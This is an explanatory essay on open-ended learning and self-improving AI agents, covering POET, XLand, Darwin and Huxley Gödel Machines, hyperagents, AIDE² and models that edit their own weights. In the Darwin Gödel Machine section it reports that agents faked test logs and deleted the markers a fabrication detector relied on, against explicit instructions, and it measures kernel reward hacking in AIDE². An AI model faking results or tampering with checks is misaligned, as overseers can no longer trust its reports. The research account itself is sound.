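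Transfers can help in ways that are hard to predict. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle without standing up properly. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand and jump. POET then copied it back to the flat ground, where it scored 349 after more practice, while the original shuffling walker reached 309 with the same amount of training. When Wang and colleagues switched transfers off, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest class.

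Training walkers directly on difficult courses also failed. Wang and colleagues trained walkers from scratch on courses that POET had created and solved, with five runs per course. On courses with wide gaps, rugged hills and high stumps, the best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to move forward and then stop in front of an obstacle, because they would lose 100 points for falling. Wang and colleagues also tried training walkers on a series of gradually harder courses, from flat ground to a target course, using as much computation as POET had. This often worked for the easiest class of targets but not for the two harder classes.

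The comparison favours POET because every target was a course it had already solved. POET can't aim for a course that someone chooses in advance. So the experiment shows that an indirect route can reach skills that direct training misses, but it doesn't show that POET would solve any hard course people gave it.

POET also ran out of new courses. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) counted the courses that were new, suitably difficult for the walkers produced so far, and eventually solved. In the original system, this count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations because the few numbers that described stumps, gaps and roughness allowed only a limited variety of courses.

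Enhanced POET draws the ground with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The network can grow during the run, which allows more intricate landscapes. Enhanced POET also replaces the handmade measure of difference between courses. It ranks all the walkers on each course and treats a course as new if the ranking is unusual. A walker that keeps one leg raised might come last on flat ground but first on a course with high stumps, which suggests that the stumps are a different kind of challenge.

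With these changes, POET kept producing and solving new courses for 60,000 iterations, which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Progress slowed slightly after 30,000 iterations because harder courses took longer to learn. Wang and colleagues still expected the system to run out of new courses eventually, since a walker can physically cross only certain kinds of ground. People had fixed the walker's body, the scoring and the two-dimensional physics, and POET could not change them.

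### Hide-and-seek

Agents can also change one another's environment. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned rewards while they were all out of sight, and the seekers earned rewards when they could see a hider. Neither team earned rewards for using the objects. The seekers couldn't move at the start of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

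| Games played | What the agents had learned |
|---|---|
| Early in training | Seekers chase hiders, who run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps out of reach before the seekers can move |
| About 380 million | Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box to the shelter |
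| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building a shelter |

The researchers had expected locking the ramps to be the final strategy. The seekers could ride boxes only because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. Discovering this was impressive exploration, but the new strategy wouldn't be much use outside that simulator.

As in ordinary self-play, each team's improvement gave the other a harder problem. The agents could also build things, so a winning strategy changed the surroundings as well as the opponent's behaviour. But they couldn't invent new objects or goals, and the paper calls the range of possible strategies "inherently bounded". When the researchers gave the trained agents other tasks, such as counting objects or building to a plan, the earlier practice helped with only some of them.

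### XLand and AdA

DeepMind's XLand varies the goals too. Each task combines a three-dimensional world with a goal for each player, and each goal is made up of simple conditions such as holding a purple sphere or being near a yellow pyramid. In hide-and-seek, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is not to be seen. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) estimate that a 9 × 9 grid alone allows more than 10<sup>16</sup> layouts, and that the conditions allow more than 10<sup>37</sup> two-player games.

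Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from. The system therefore tests each proposed task with the agent and with a player that moves at random. It uses the task only if the random player does badly and the agent does clearly better but does not yet score highly.

The thresholds for this filter also change. Several agents train in parallel, each with its own thresholds. When one agent clearly outperforms another on validation tasks, its weights and thresholds replace the other's, with small changes to the thresholds. This process meets Lewontin's three conditions for evolution, although people chose the score that decides which agents get copied. The process also improves part of the training procedure, because agents inherit settings that determine what they practise.

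After training on 700,000 games, the agent earned some reward in every held-out evaluation task that people could solve, including hide-and-seek and capture the flag. This is a low bar, because the agent earns reward whenever its goal is satisfied, even for a moment. A harder test is whether an agent can work out an unfamiliar task by trial and error.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained to do this. In its version of XLand, the rules of the world also vary. In one task, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. When the system hides these rules, the agent has to experiment. There are more than 10<sup>40</sup> possible tasks, and the main single-player version of AdA trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion.

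AdA gets several attempts at each new task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each, so even 13 attempts take less than nine minutes. Its weights don't change during these attempts, but its memory carries over from one attempt to the next. It improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 unseen test tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved about as quickly as human players, though the humans reported lag that may have lowered their scores.

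AdA adapts on two timescales, since slow training produced a network that adapts within minutes. Evolution similarly produced animals that learn, although DeepMind designed AdA's memory and chose the training procedure.

AdA did much better when trained on tasks near the limit of its abilities than on tasks picked at random. The selected tasks gradually became more complex, although the selection method didn't directly reward complexity. Training on the pool of 25 billion tasks also worked better than training on 200 million, especially for larger networks.

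But a huge number of tasks can contain little variety. AdA failed a task that human players managed, in which it had to use one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. People had fixed the shapes, the physical interactions and the kinds of goal conditions, and the system could only recombine them.

### A language model that judges what is interesting

A difficulty filter can also waste training time on trivial variations. An agent that has learned to collect two pieces of wood may next be set to collect three, then four, and so on indefinitely, because each task is slightly harder than the last. In 2023, Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune introduced OMNI, which uses a language model to avoid this. OMNI gives the model the tasks the agent already does well, and the model picks out others that would be interestingly different. The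 agent then practises tasks that are interesting and learnable. The model's choices play the same role as the clicks of Picbreeder's visitors, but they are based on what it has learned about human interests from text.

OMNI still needs an environment in which its tasks can take place. In OMNI-EPIC, which followed in 2024, language models write the environments too. One round works like this:

1. A language model reads descriptions of earlier tasks, including some that agents failed, and proposes a new one.
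2. It writes the task as code, including the objects, the reward and a test for success.
3. A model compares the task with similar ones in an archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly different.
4. An agent trains on the task, and the system stores the task and the result for later rounds.

OMNI-EPIC describes environments in code, so in principle it can create any environment that a computer can simulate, a far wider range than POET's terrain. But the researchers limited it to one physics simulator and a few robot bodies. Its longest demonstration skipped the training and assumed that agents had learned every task, so it is good evidence that the language model can keep proposing varied tasks, but not that agents can keep learning them.

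The judge is another possible limit because it doesn't learn from the agents' discoveries. It may reject a useful new kind of task because nothing similar was described as interesting in its training text. Generated code can also contain mistakes. *Agent2World* (2025) describes a way to catch some of them, in which one language-model agent writes a simulated world, others test it, and the first uses their reports to repair it. A world that passes these tests is more likely to work as intended, but its task may still not be worth learning.

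### Worlds generated by neural networks

A world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen after an action. MuZero used one to plan its moves in games. Newer systems use world models to generate the environment, so an agent can practise without a conventional simulator.

*SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that practised in worlds generated by Genie 3, a DeepMind model that produces the next view of a scene in response to the agent's actions. A reward model based on Google's Gemini scored the agent's attempts, and the agent then trained on its own experience. Its performance on the training tasks improved. The paper calls this the "first preliminary working example" of learning inside a universal world model. The result is early evidence that the method works at all, but it gives little indication of how long an agent could keep improving this way.

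World models can also imitate computer systems. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model that predicts how seven kinds of environment, including command-line terminals and graphical interfaces, respond to an agent. The model learned partly from recorded sessions and agents' earlier work. When an agent types a command, the model predicts what the terminal would print, so no real computer has to run the command.

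World models let agents practice more cheaply and safely, and one model can cover situations that would otherwise need many separate simulators. But *False Prophets* (2026) notes that a world model is less reliable than a virtual machine or a physics simulation. If the model wrongly predicts that a command will succeed, the agent may learn to rely on that command.

The risk is greater when a learned model also supplies the reward. In *RoboScape-R* (2025), a world model generates what a robot would see after each action, and another model generates an image of the completed task. The system uses this image to reward the robot, so people don't have to write a separate reward for each task. But a robot could score well by exploiting errors in either model, as the hide-and-seek agents exploited their simulator's physics.

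An agent that has only learned to exploit its world model's mistakes should score worse when tested in another environment. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) describes a procedure that first trains the world and reward models on data from a conventional simulator and then freezes them. A robot controller trains entirely inside the learned world and is then tested in the original simulator. That simulator is also an approximation, so the researchers test transfer to a physical robot separately.

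## Agents that rewrite their own code

In nearly all the systems described so far, people wrote the improvement procedure, and the system did not change it. But the harness around a language model is ordinary code, and language models can write code, so an agent can edit the program it runs on.

In the early 1980s, before language models, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO rewrote its own rules of thumb for solving problems. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that EURISKO depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and discard unproductive rules. A program that edits itself without such help needs another way to tell good changes from bad ones, and the most demanding test proposed is a mathematical proof that a change is good.

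### Changing only after a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that rewrites itself only once it has proved that the rewrite will help. It exists only on paper. Its initial software has one part that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. The software also contains axioms, statements the machine takes as true, which describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its environment, and the quantity it should maximise:

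*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r* is the reward at each time step, *t* is the present, *T* is the end of the machine's life, and E is the average over what might happen. The machine searches for code that would change its software and a proof that running this code now gives a higher *u* than leaving the software as it is. When it finds both, it runs the code. The code can change any part of the software, including the proof search.

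While the machine leaves its software unchanged, it keeps searching for a better rewrite. Suppose switching to one rewrite now would give an expected reward of 110, never changing would give 100, and waiting for a better rewrite would give 120. The relevant comparison is between 110 and 120, and if the machine's axioms are consistent, it cannot prove that switching now is better. It therefore never accepts a small improvement that would make it miss a larger one. Schmidhuber calls the self-changes it does accept globally optimal.

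This guarantee covers only what the machine can prove. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some useful rewrites however long it searches. In practice, the bigger problem is predicting what a rewrite will do. It may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the faster version, but it is much harder to prove that a coding agent would benefit from a new tool for running tests, an example from *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The tool might help the language model or confuse it, depending on how the model was trained. A proof would need axioms that predict how a network with billions of weights will respond to the tool, and nobody knows how to write them.

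Schmidhuber answered concerns about the limits of proof by arguing that if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, people can't do much either. But in practice people make the change and see whether it works, which is quite effective.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test. It starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round produces one new agent:

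1. *Choose a parent.* The system picks an agent from an archive. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. *Find a weakness.* The parent examines records of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. *Edit the code.* The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, and the edited copy is the child.
4. *Test the child.* The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it shows basic competence, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a larger set.
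5. *Store it.* The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it did worse than its parent.

The preference for agents with few children can outweigh a difference in scores. If an agent's chance of selection were proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of children, an agent that scored 50% and had nine children would get a weight of 0.05. One that scored 30% and had one child would get 0.15, so it would be three times as likely to be selected.

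This process meets Lewontin's conditions for evolution, since agents differ, successful ones tend to have more children, and children inherit their parent's code. But the variation is far from random, because a language model analyzes the parent's failures before writing the change.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench (problems from real Python projects) and Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages). The first agent solved 20.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best solved 50.0%, about as many as the best human-designed open-source agent checked by the benchmark's organisers. On Polyglot the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to pick it, so some of its apparent advantage came from luck or a fit to those particular tasks.

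The improvements were sensible engineering. The agents learned to view selected lines instead of whole files and to replace a specific piece of text instead of rewriting everything. They also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best one. Most of these changes also helped with other language models. When the researchers replaced the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used during the run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%. The gains carried over less evenly between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting score, but the one evolved on Polyglot reached only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

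Two further experiments removed parts of the system. In one, the first agent made all the edits, however good its descendants became. Scores rose early but soon levelled off. The other had no archive, so the system always edited the latest working agent, and one bad change made all later progress harder. The full system could go back to an earlier agent, or keep working on a promising line after a setback. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents.

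Some agents also cheated. Sakana AI, a Japanese company whose researchers took part in the project, reported that agents had written fake logs that made it look as if they had run software tests. When the researchers tried using the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce such fabrications, an agent sometimes removed the markers that the detection code relied on, despite being explicitly told not to, and the code then reported success. This is reward hacking, and it was possible because these agents, unlike AlphaGo Zero, could tamper with what their evaluator measured. But the archive kept every change, so the researchers could find the edit responsible.

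### Choosing parents by their descendants

An agent that scores well may still be a poor starting point for further changes. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates a potential parent by the combined results of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solved 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solved 20 of 60, while agent B solved 10 of 20 and its descendants solved 45 of 60. A has the higher individual score, but its clade's success rate is 40% and B's is 69%. The machine would usually choose B, though it compares values drawn at random from a range around each clade's estimated success rate, so that clades with few results still have a chance of being chosen. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe this rule in *Mendel Gödel Machine*.

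*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a theorem that connects the rule to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Under certain assumptions, a machine that knew the true potential of every clade could do what a Gödel machine does. A real machine can only estimate that potential from test results, so the theorem is a reason to try the rule but doesn't guarantee that it works.

### Letting lineages share

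In both machines, agents learn only from the history of their own lineage, so a useful tool invented in one lineage never reaches the others. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) selects two parents at a time and gives each the records of both, including past code changes and failures. Bacteria do something similar when they pick up resistance genes from their neighbours.

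Their system picks parents by success rate multiplied by the square root of novelty. It measures novelty as novelty search does, except that the distance between two agents depends on which tasks they solve. An agent with a success rate of 60% and a novelty of 0.04 scores 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The system would instead pick an agent with a success rate of 50% and a novelty of 0.09, which scores 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

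With the same number of agents, the groups reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version of the benchmark, compared with 56.7% for a system modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine. On Polyglot they reached 88.3%, compared with 68.3%. The best agent in the groups had combined eight of nine important tool improvements. The best agent in the system without sharing had five, although other branches had discovered the remaining four. Weng and colleagues switched both systems to a stronger language model partway through, so the comparison between the methods is fair, but the total rise in scores overstates self-improvement.

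In the Mendel Gödel Machine, agents share experience more selectively. An agent that failed a task can study how an agent from another lineage attempted it and adapt the useful behaviour to its own code. Liu, Liu and colleagues raised the Polyglot score of a fairly small open model from Alibaba from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the harness.

### Improving without a score

Testing every child agent is expensive. Weng and colleagues put the cost of one SWE-bench run at about $13,000, most of it for evaluation. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, November 2026) introduced ELITE, which doesn't test its agents on any coding tasks while they evolve.

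In each generation, a language model reads the parent agent's code and proposes seven improvements. It applies each one to a separate copy of the parent, and simple checks remove any version that doesn't run properly. The model then compares the code of the surviving versions, decides which changes would work together, and writes a single child that combines them. If the child passes stricter checks, it replaces the parent.

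Ren, Rong and colleagues compared ELITE with the two earlier machines, starting from the same agent and using the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The earlier machines used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their evolution. These are average success rates over three runs:

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours to evolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – |
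| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 |

The first column overstates how well the two earlier machines did, because it measures them on the same 60 tasks they had used to select agents. On the other two benchmarks, ELITE improved on the starting agent, but the earlier machines hardly did. Repeated selection on a small benchmark apparently produced agents that were good mainly at that benchmark.

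The agents improve even though nothing measures whether they have improved, probably because the language model already knows a lot about good software and the starting agent was very basic. In the first successful generation of one run, six of the seven proposed versions scored between 76.7% and 83.3% when the researchers tested them afterwards, and the seventh scored 3.3%. Nearly any reasonable change helped, and the main danger was breaking something. When Ren, Rong and colleagues removed the checks that catch broken code, the average score over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. Godfrey-Smith's point about directed variation applies here, since most of the improvement came from the proposals and little from selection.

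Such easy gains may run out quickly. That first generation raised the agent's score from 60.0% to 81.7%, but the next four successful generations added only 5 percentage points in total, with two setbacks along the way.

### Editing the editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine becomes better at changing itself only because both its task and its self-modification involve programming. An agent that evolved to write better poetry would not necessarily become better at editing code. People also wrote the step that turns an agent's failures into instructions for the next change, and the agents can't alter it.

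Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. The system still keeps an archive. In coding, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although nobody had designed them specifically for coding. The researchers also had them predict whether a conference would accept a research paper, and write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The scores below are medians over five runs, measured on tasks that the agents had not used during evolution:

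| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The same, adapted by people to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The difference between the last two rows is not statistically significant, so the fairest reading is that hyperagents did for themselves what people had to do for the older system. They added code to track their scores across generations and built a memory of what had worked. One entry recorded that an agent had accepted far too many papers after an overcorrection, and included a plan for stricter rules in the next version.

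### AIDE², an agent that improves a research agent

Most of these systems began with very simple agents, which are easy to improve. A harder test is whether such a loop can outdo an agent that skilled people have spent years refining. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at the company Weco AI tried this with a system called AIDE², described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026).

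The system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a working program and a measurable goal, such as training a more accurate model. It writes and tests new versions until it has spent a fixed amount of money, then submits one. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the system runs the rewritten agent on a set of these tasks to find out whether it does better research.

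While the research agent works, it can see how well its programs do on public data. The outer loop grades it on hidden data:

*g* = (1/*T*) × (sum of the hidden scores on all *T* tasks)

This makes it harder to succeed by exploiting quirks of the public data. About a quarter of the rewrites that the system graded and rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public scores. The fixed budget also prevents an agent from winning just by spending more. AIDE² always edits the best agent so far and accepts a rewrite only if it gets a higher grade than that agent. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, it does not use weaker agents as stepping stones.

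In the main run, which lasted eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two other runs accepted two and four rewrites. These grades are noisy, and Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as too small to mean much. Among 99 proposals, a few will probably score higher by chance, and once the system accepts one of these, every later rewrite builds on it.

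Results on outside benchmarks are therefore better evidence. The agents' numbers in this table give the step at which the loop produced them:

| Agent | ALE-Bench (programming contests) | MLE-Bench (machine learning) | FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 | 0.678 | 15.0% | 0.262 |
| Agent 47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 19.7% | 0.798 |
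| Agent 85 | 1,790 | 0.722 | 19.9% | 0.793 |
| Human-built agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 19.6% | 0.404 |

Agent 85, the last one accepted, matched or beat the human-built agent on all four. The two were practically level on FML-Bench. Agent 85 led by a large margin on ALE-Bench, but the human-built agent did no better there than the stripped-down starting agent, so it was not hard to beat. The weather result is striking because none of the tasks used for selection involved weather or physics, but it rests on one task with three runs per agent. Agent 85 found the same kind of change to the forecasting program in each of its runs, and the human-built agent came close to that change at most once.

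Some of the gains come from changes in the agent's code. The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring program and included the full history of its attempts in each request to the language model. Agent 85 switches between five strategies, such as cautious changes and complete rewrites, and regularly tries a different strategy on its best program. It also summarises its history, which made the typical request about 7 times shorter on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench by the end of a run. Shorter requests cost less, so the same budget pays for more attempts.

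Some of what the agent acquired was not useful, just as some changes in a genome make no difference to fitness. One accepted rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing a program that had scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed the rule over the outside tests, they found it had never changed a choice.

Reward hacking fell too, although the grade did not measure it. The researchers had agents speed up small programs for graphics chips, called kernels, and then tested the kernels in real training runs. They counted a case as reward hacking if a kernel looked faster on its own but lost more than half of that speed-up in the real run, or crashed. The rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for agent 47 and 32% for agent 85. The human-built agent's rate was also 39%, but with only 38 cases, the gap between it and agent 85 is about three cases. Nobody knows which rewrite was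 responsible for the fall. One possible cause is that agent 85, when requesting code, reminds the model that hidden data will determine the score.

### Does a better agent make better improvements?

Srikanth and colleagues call AIDE² recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. But the human-built agent did all the editing in the eight-day run, so the run was not yet recursive by the stricter definition used here. It shows that an AI agent can improve another agent many times, but provides little evidence about recursive gain, the extent to which an improved system is also better at producing the next improvement.

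The researchers tested this separately, in what they call an ignition test. Every run started with agent 47 as the agent to improve. Agent 47 also did the editing in three runs, and the human-built agent did it in three others. After 50 steps the average grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The runs edited by agent 47 got close to their final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent, which might mean that agent 47 improves agents faster. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because each editor had only three runs. They would need more runs and outside tests of the agents each run produced, which they say would cost too much.

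Both averages are also very close to the 0.778 that the main run reached. Perhaps there was little left to gain on these tasks with that language model, so even a much better editor could hardly have scored much higher.

*Hyperagents* seems to offer much stronger evidence. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moved hyperagents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing robot rewards to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. They froze the meta agent, let it produce up to 50 new task agents, and measured how much the best one improved on the first. The median gain was 0.0 with the original meta agent and 0.630 with the evolved ones. The gain was still 0.620 when the researchers transferred only the meta agent, but 0.100 when they transferred only the task agent, so the hyperagents mainly carried over skill at improving agents.

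The size of the gain is misleading, though. The first task agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, and the language model inside it may already have been able to grade maths reasonably well. Much of the 0.630 could have come from fixing the format. The evolved meta agents managed this and the original one usually didn't, which is some progress, but it falls far short of showing that they could keep finding improvements once the easy ones were gone.

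A longer experiment suggests that their advantage was mostly a head start. This time the meta agents could keep changing. After 200 rounds, hyperagents with the earlier experience scored 0.640 and those starting fresh scored 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

| Test | Improved editor | Comparison editor | Difference |
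|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents, 50 rounds, meta agent frozen | Gain of 0.630 | Gain of 0.0 (original meta agent) | Significant, but partly a matter of format |
| Hyperagents, 200 rounds, meta agent free to change | Score of 0.640 | Score of 0.610 (fresh start) | Not significant |
| AIDE², 50 steps | Grade of 0.780 | Grade of 0.782 (human-built agent) | Inconclusive |

The evolved meta agents had to beat a very basic one, while agent 47 had to beat a human design that took two years' work. Together, the experiments suggest that agents can learn to improve agents, and can become roughly as good at it as a well-made human design. Neither experiment shows an agent surpassing such a design and then using that advantage to improve further.

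A smaller result is consistent with the first *Hyperagents* test. In *Predict Before You Modify*, Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026) gave hyperagents a forecaster that predicts which tasks a proposed edit would solve. If the forecast is worse than the parent's score, the meta agent can revise the edit once before testing. On unseen coding tasks, the median gain was 13.25 percentage points with the forecaster and 5.42 without it. The meta agent also rewrites the forecaster. This part of the improvement process improved with experience, though not very reliably, with new versions making better predictions in 19 of 28 comparisons.

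### What the agents could not change

All these agents rewrote their harness but did not change their language model's weights. Zhang, Hu and colleagues imagine a later system that edits its own training code and trains a new model, but they did not attempt this because of the cost and complexity. People also chose the benchmarks, or in ELITE's case the validity checks, and wrote the rule for which agents to keep. *Hyperagents* includes a preliminary experiment in which agents helped to design the rule for choosing parents, and Ren, Rong and colleagues mention a Red Queen Gödel Machine that changes its evaluation criteria as it runs. Giving agents more control over their evaluator would remove a limit on what they can become, but would also make it easier for them to cheat as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did.

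How much the frozen weights matter depends on the task. In Ren, Rong and colleagues' comparison, the starting agent that had scored 20.0% on SWE-bench in 2025 scored 64.0% on a different sample of tasks with a newer language model, before changing any of its own code. That gain is larger than the one the Darwin Gödel Machine made in two weeks of rewriting. In the AIDE² results on ALE-Bench, by contrast, agent 85 with Google's small Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858, while the starting agent with Anthropic's much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 on the same budget. But on MLE-Bench, where Fable 5 was the strongest model tested, replacing the starting agent with agent 85 made no clear difference to Fable 5's score.

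## AI systems that train their successors

To build a better successor, an AI system would usually have to change the language model's weights as well as its harness, as developers do when they make a new model.

### What making a model involves

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and solve problems, partly from worked examples and partly through reinforcement learning. Most of the work happens around these training runs. The research group Epoch AI divides it into six phases, which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses to classify what its coding agents do:

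1. *Decide* what to work on, what to continue and where to spend resources.
2. *Design* ideas and plan how to test them.
3. *Build* the code and the datasets.
4. *Run* the training and the tests, and keep the hardware working.
5. *Analyse* the results.
6. *Communicate* findings and decisions.

AI systems have taken over parts of the work of training their successors, both in small experiments and at the companies that build the largest models. The division of work between people and AI is fairly easy to see in the experiments but harder to see at the companies.

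### Models that write their own study notes

Training a model on a text doesn't necessarily teach it much. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model with seven billion weights on short passages, then asked it questions without showing it the passages. It answered 33.5% correctly, up from 32.7% before training. Their system, SEAL, teaches the model to turn a passage into better training material, much as a student might take notes.

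SEAL has two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes notes stating what follows from it. If the passage says that a port opened in 1852 and a railway two years later, the model might write that the railway opened in 1854. The system trains a temporary copy of the model on the passage and the notes, then tests the copy on questions about the passage. In the outer loop, the model writes five sets of notes for each of 50 passages. For each passage, the system picks the set that produced the best copy and trains the model to write more notes like it.

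| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the original model's notes | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and notes after SEAL's outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

After two rounds of the outer loop, the small model's notes were slightly better for this purpose than those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But a good part of the gain came from taking notes at all. With 200 passages, the original model's notes added 8.8 points and the outer loop only another 2.8. Further rounds brought diminishing returns.

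Zweiger and colleagues also had a small model choose its own training settings for visual puzzles from ARC, a benchmark where the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. The model could rotate or flip the examples to make more of them, and decide how fast and how long to train. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before it had practised choosing. The test was small, with five attempts at each of eight puzzles. The researchers had picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right settings, and it solved all of them with settings chosen by people.

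SEAL is recursive in a narrow sense, because the model that has learned to write better notes also writes the next batch. But people supply the passages, questions and answers. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a model could in principle modify itself with any code, whereas SEAL lets it choose only the training data and settings for a fixed update method.

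The changes also interfere with one another. When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on a series of passages and kept every update, its scores on earlier passages gradually fell. SEAL has no mechanism to prevent this, so a successor can lose some of what its predecessor knew.

### Editing weights without training

In November 2026, two research groups had language models read a network's weights and write new values for some of them, without any training. Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Alibaba's small model Qwen3.5-0.8B. The small model tended to repeat itself until it reached its limit of 32,768 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In an initial test, 85 of 96 answers reached this limit.

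Astra traced the repetition to a pattern in two of the network's layers and weakened that pattern. It changed 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total. The small model's score on the maths benchmark MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, according to *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Its score on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, rose from 13.8% to 67.1%.

The share of answers that ran out of space fell from 93% to 33.1%, so the small model could finish problems it already had the ability to solve. Astra had not taught it any maths. When Astra tried to improve Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself, the MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. Takehi and colleagues concluded that editing can remove obstacles to an ability but can't necessarily create one.

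Astra is also far more capable than the model it edited. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) instead had a model edit its own weights, using a version of Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights. In each session, the model received its graded answers to practice maths problems. It could run code on a copy of its weights up to 200 times and test itself up to 20 times. The researchers blocked the calculations that ordinary training uses, so every new weight value had to come from code the model wrote.

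In one session, the model noticed that 80.5% of its practice answers had run out of space, but that 96% of the answers it finished were correct. It decided to look for whatever kept it from stopping. As a network reads and writes text, each layer adds to a long list of numbers called the hidden state. The model compared the average hidden state in 20 answers that finished with the average in 20 that didn't. The difference gave it a direction *u*, scaled to length 1. In two matrices (tables of weights) through which one layer adds to the hidden state, it replaced the weights *W* with

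*W* − 0.05 *uu*<sup>T</sup>*W*

This removes 5% of the matrix's output along *u* and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if *u* is (1, 0), an output of (3, 4) becomes (2.85, 4). Accuracy on problems the model had never seen rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

As a safeguard in other sessions, the system tested each proposed edit once on problems the model could not otherwise use, and the model then decided whether to submit it. In eight such sessions, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% by adding 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type, which again left fewer answers unfinished. The other two gained 4.0 and 0.5 points, and The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) notes that the smaller gain could easily be chance.

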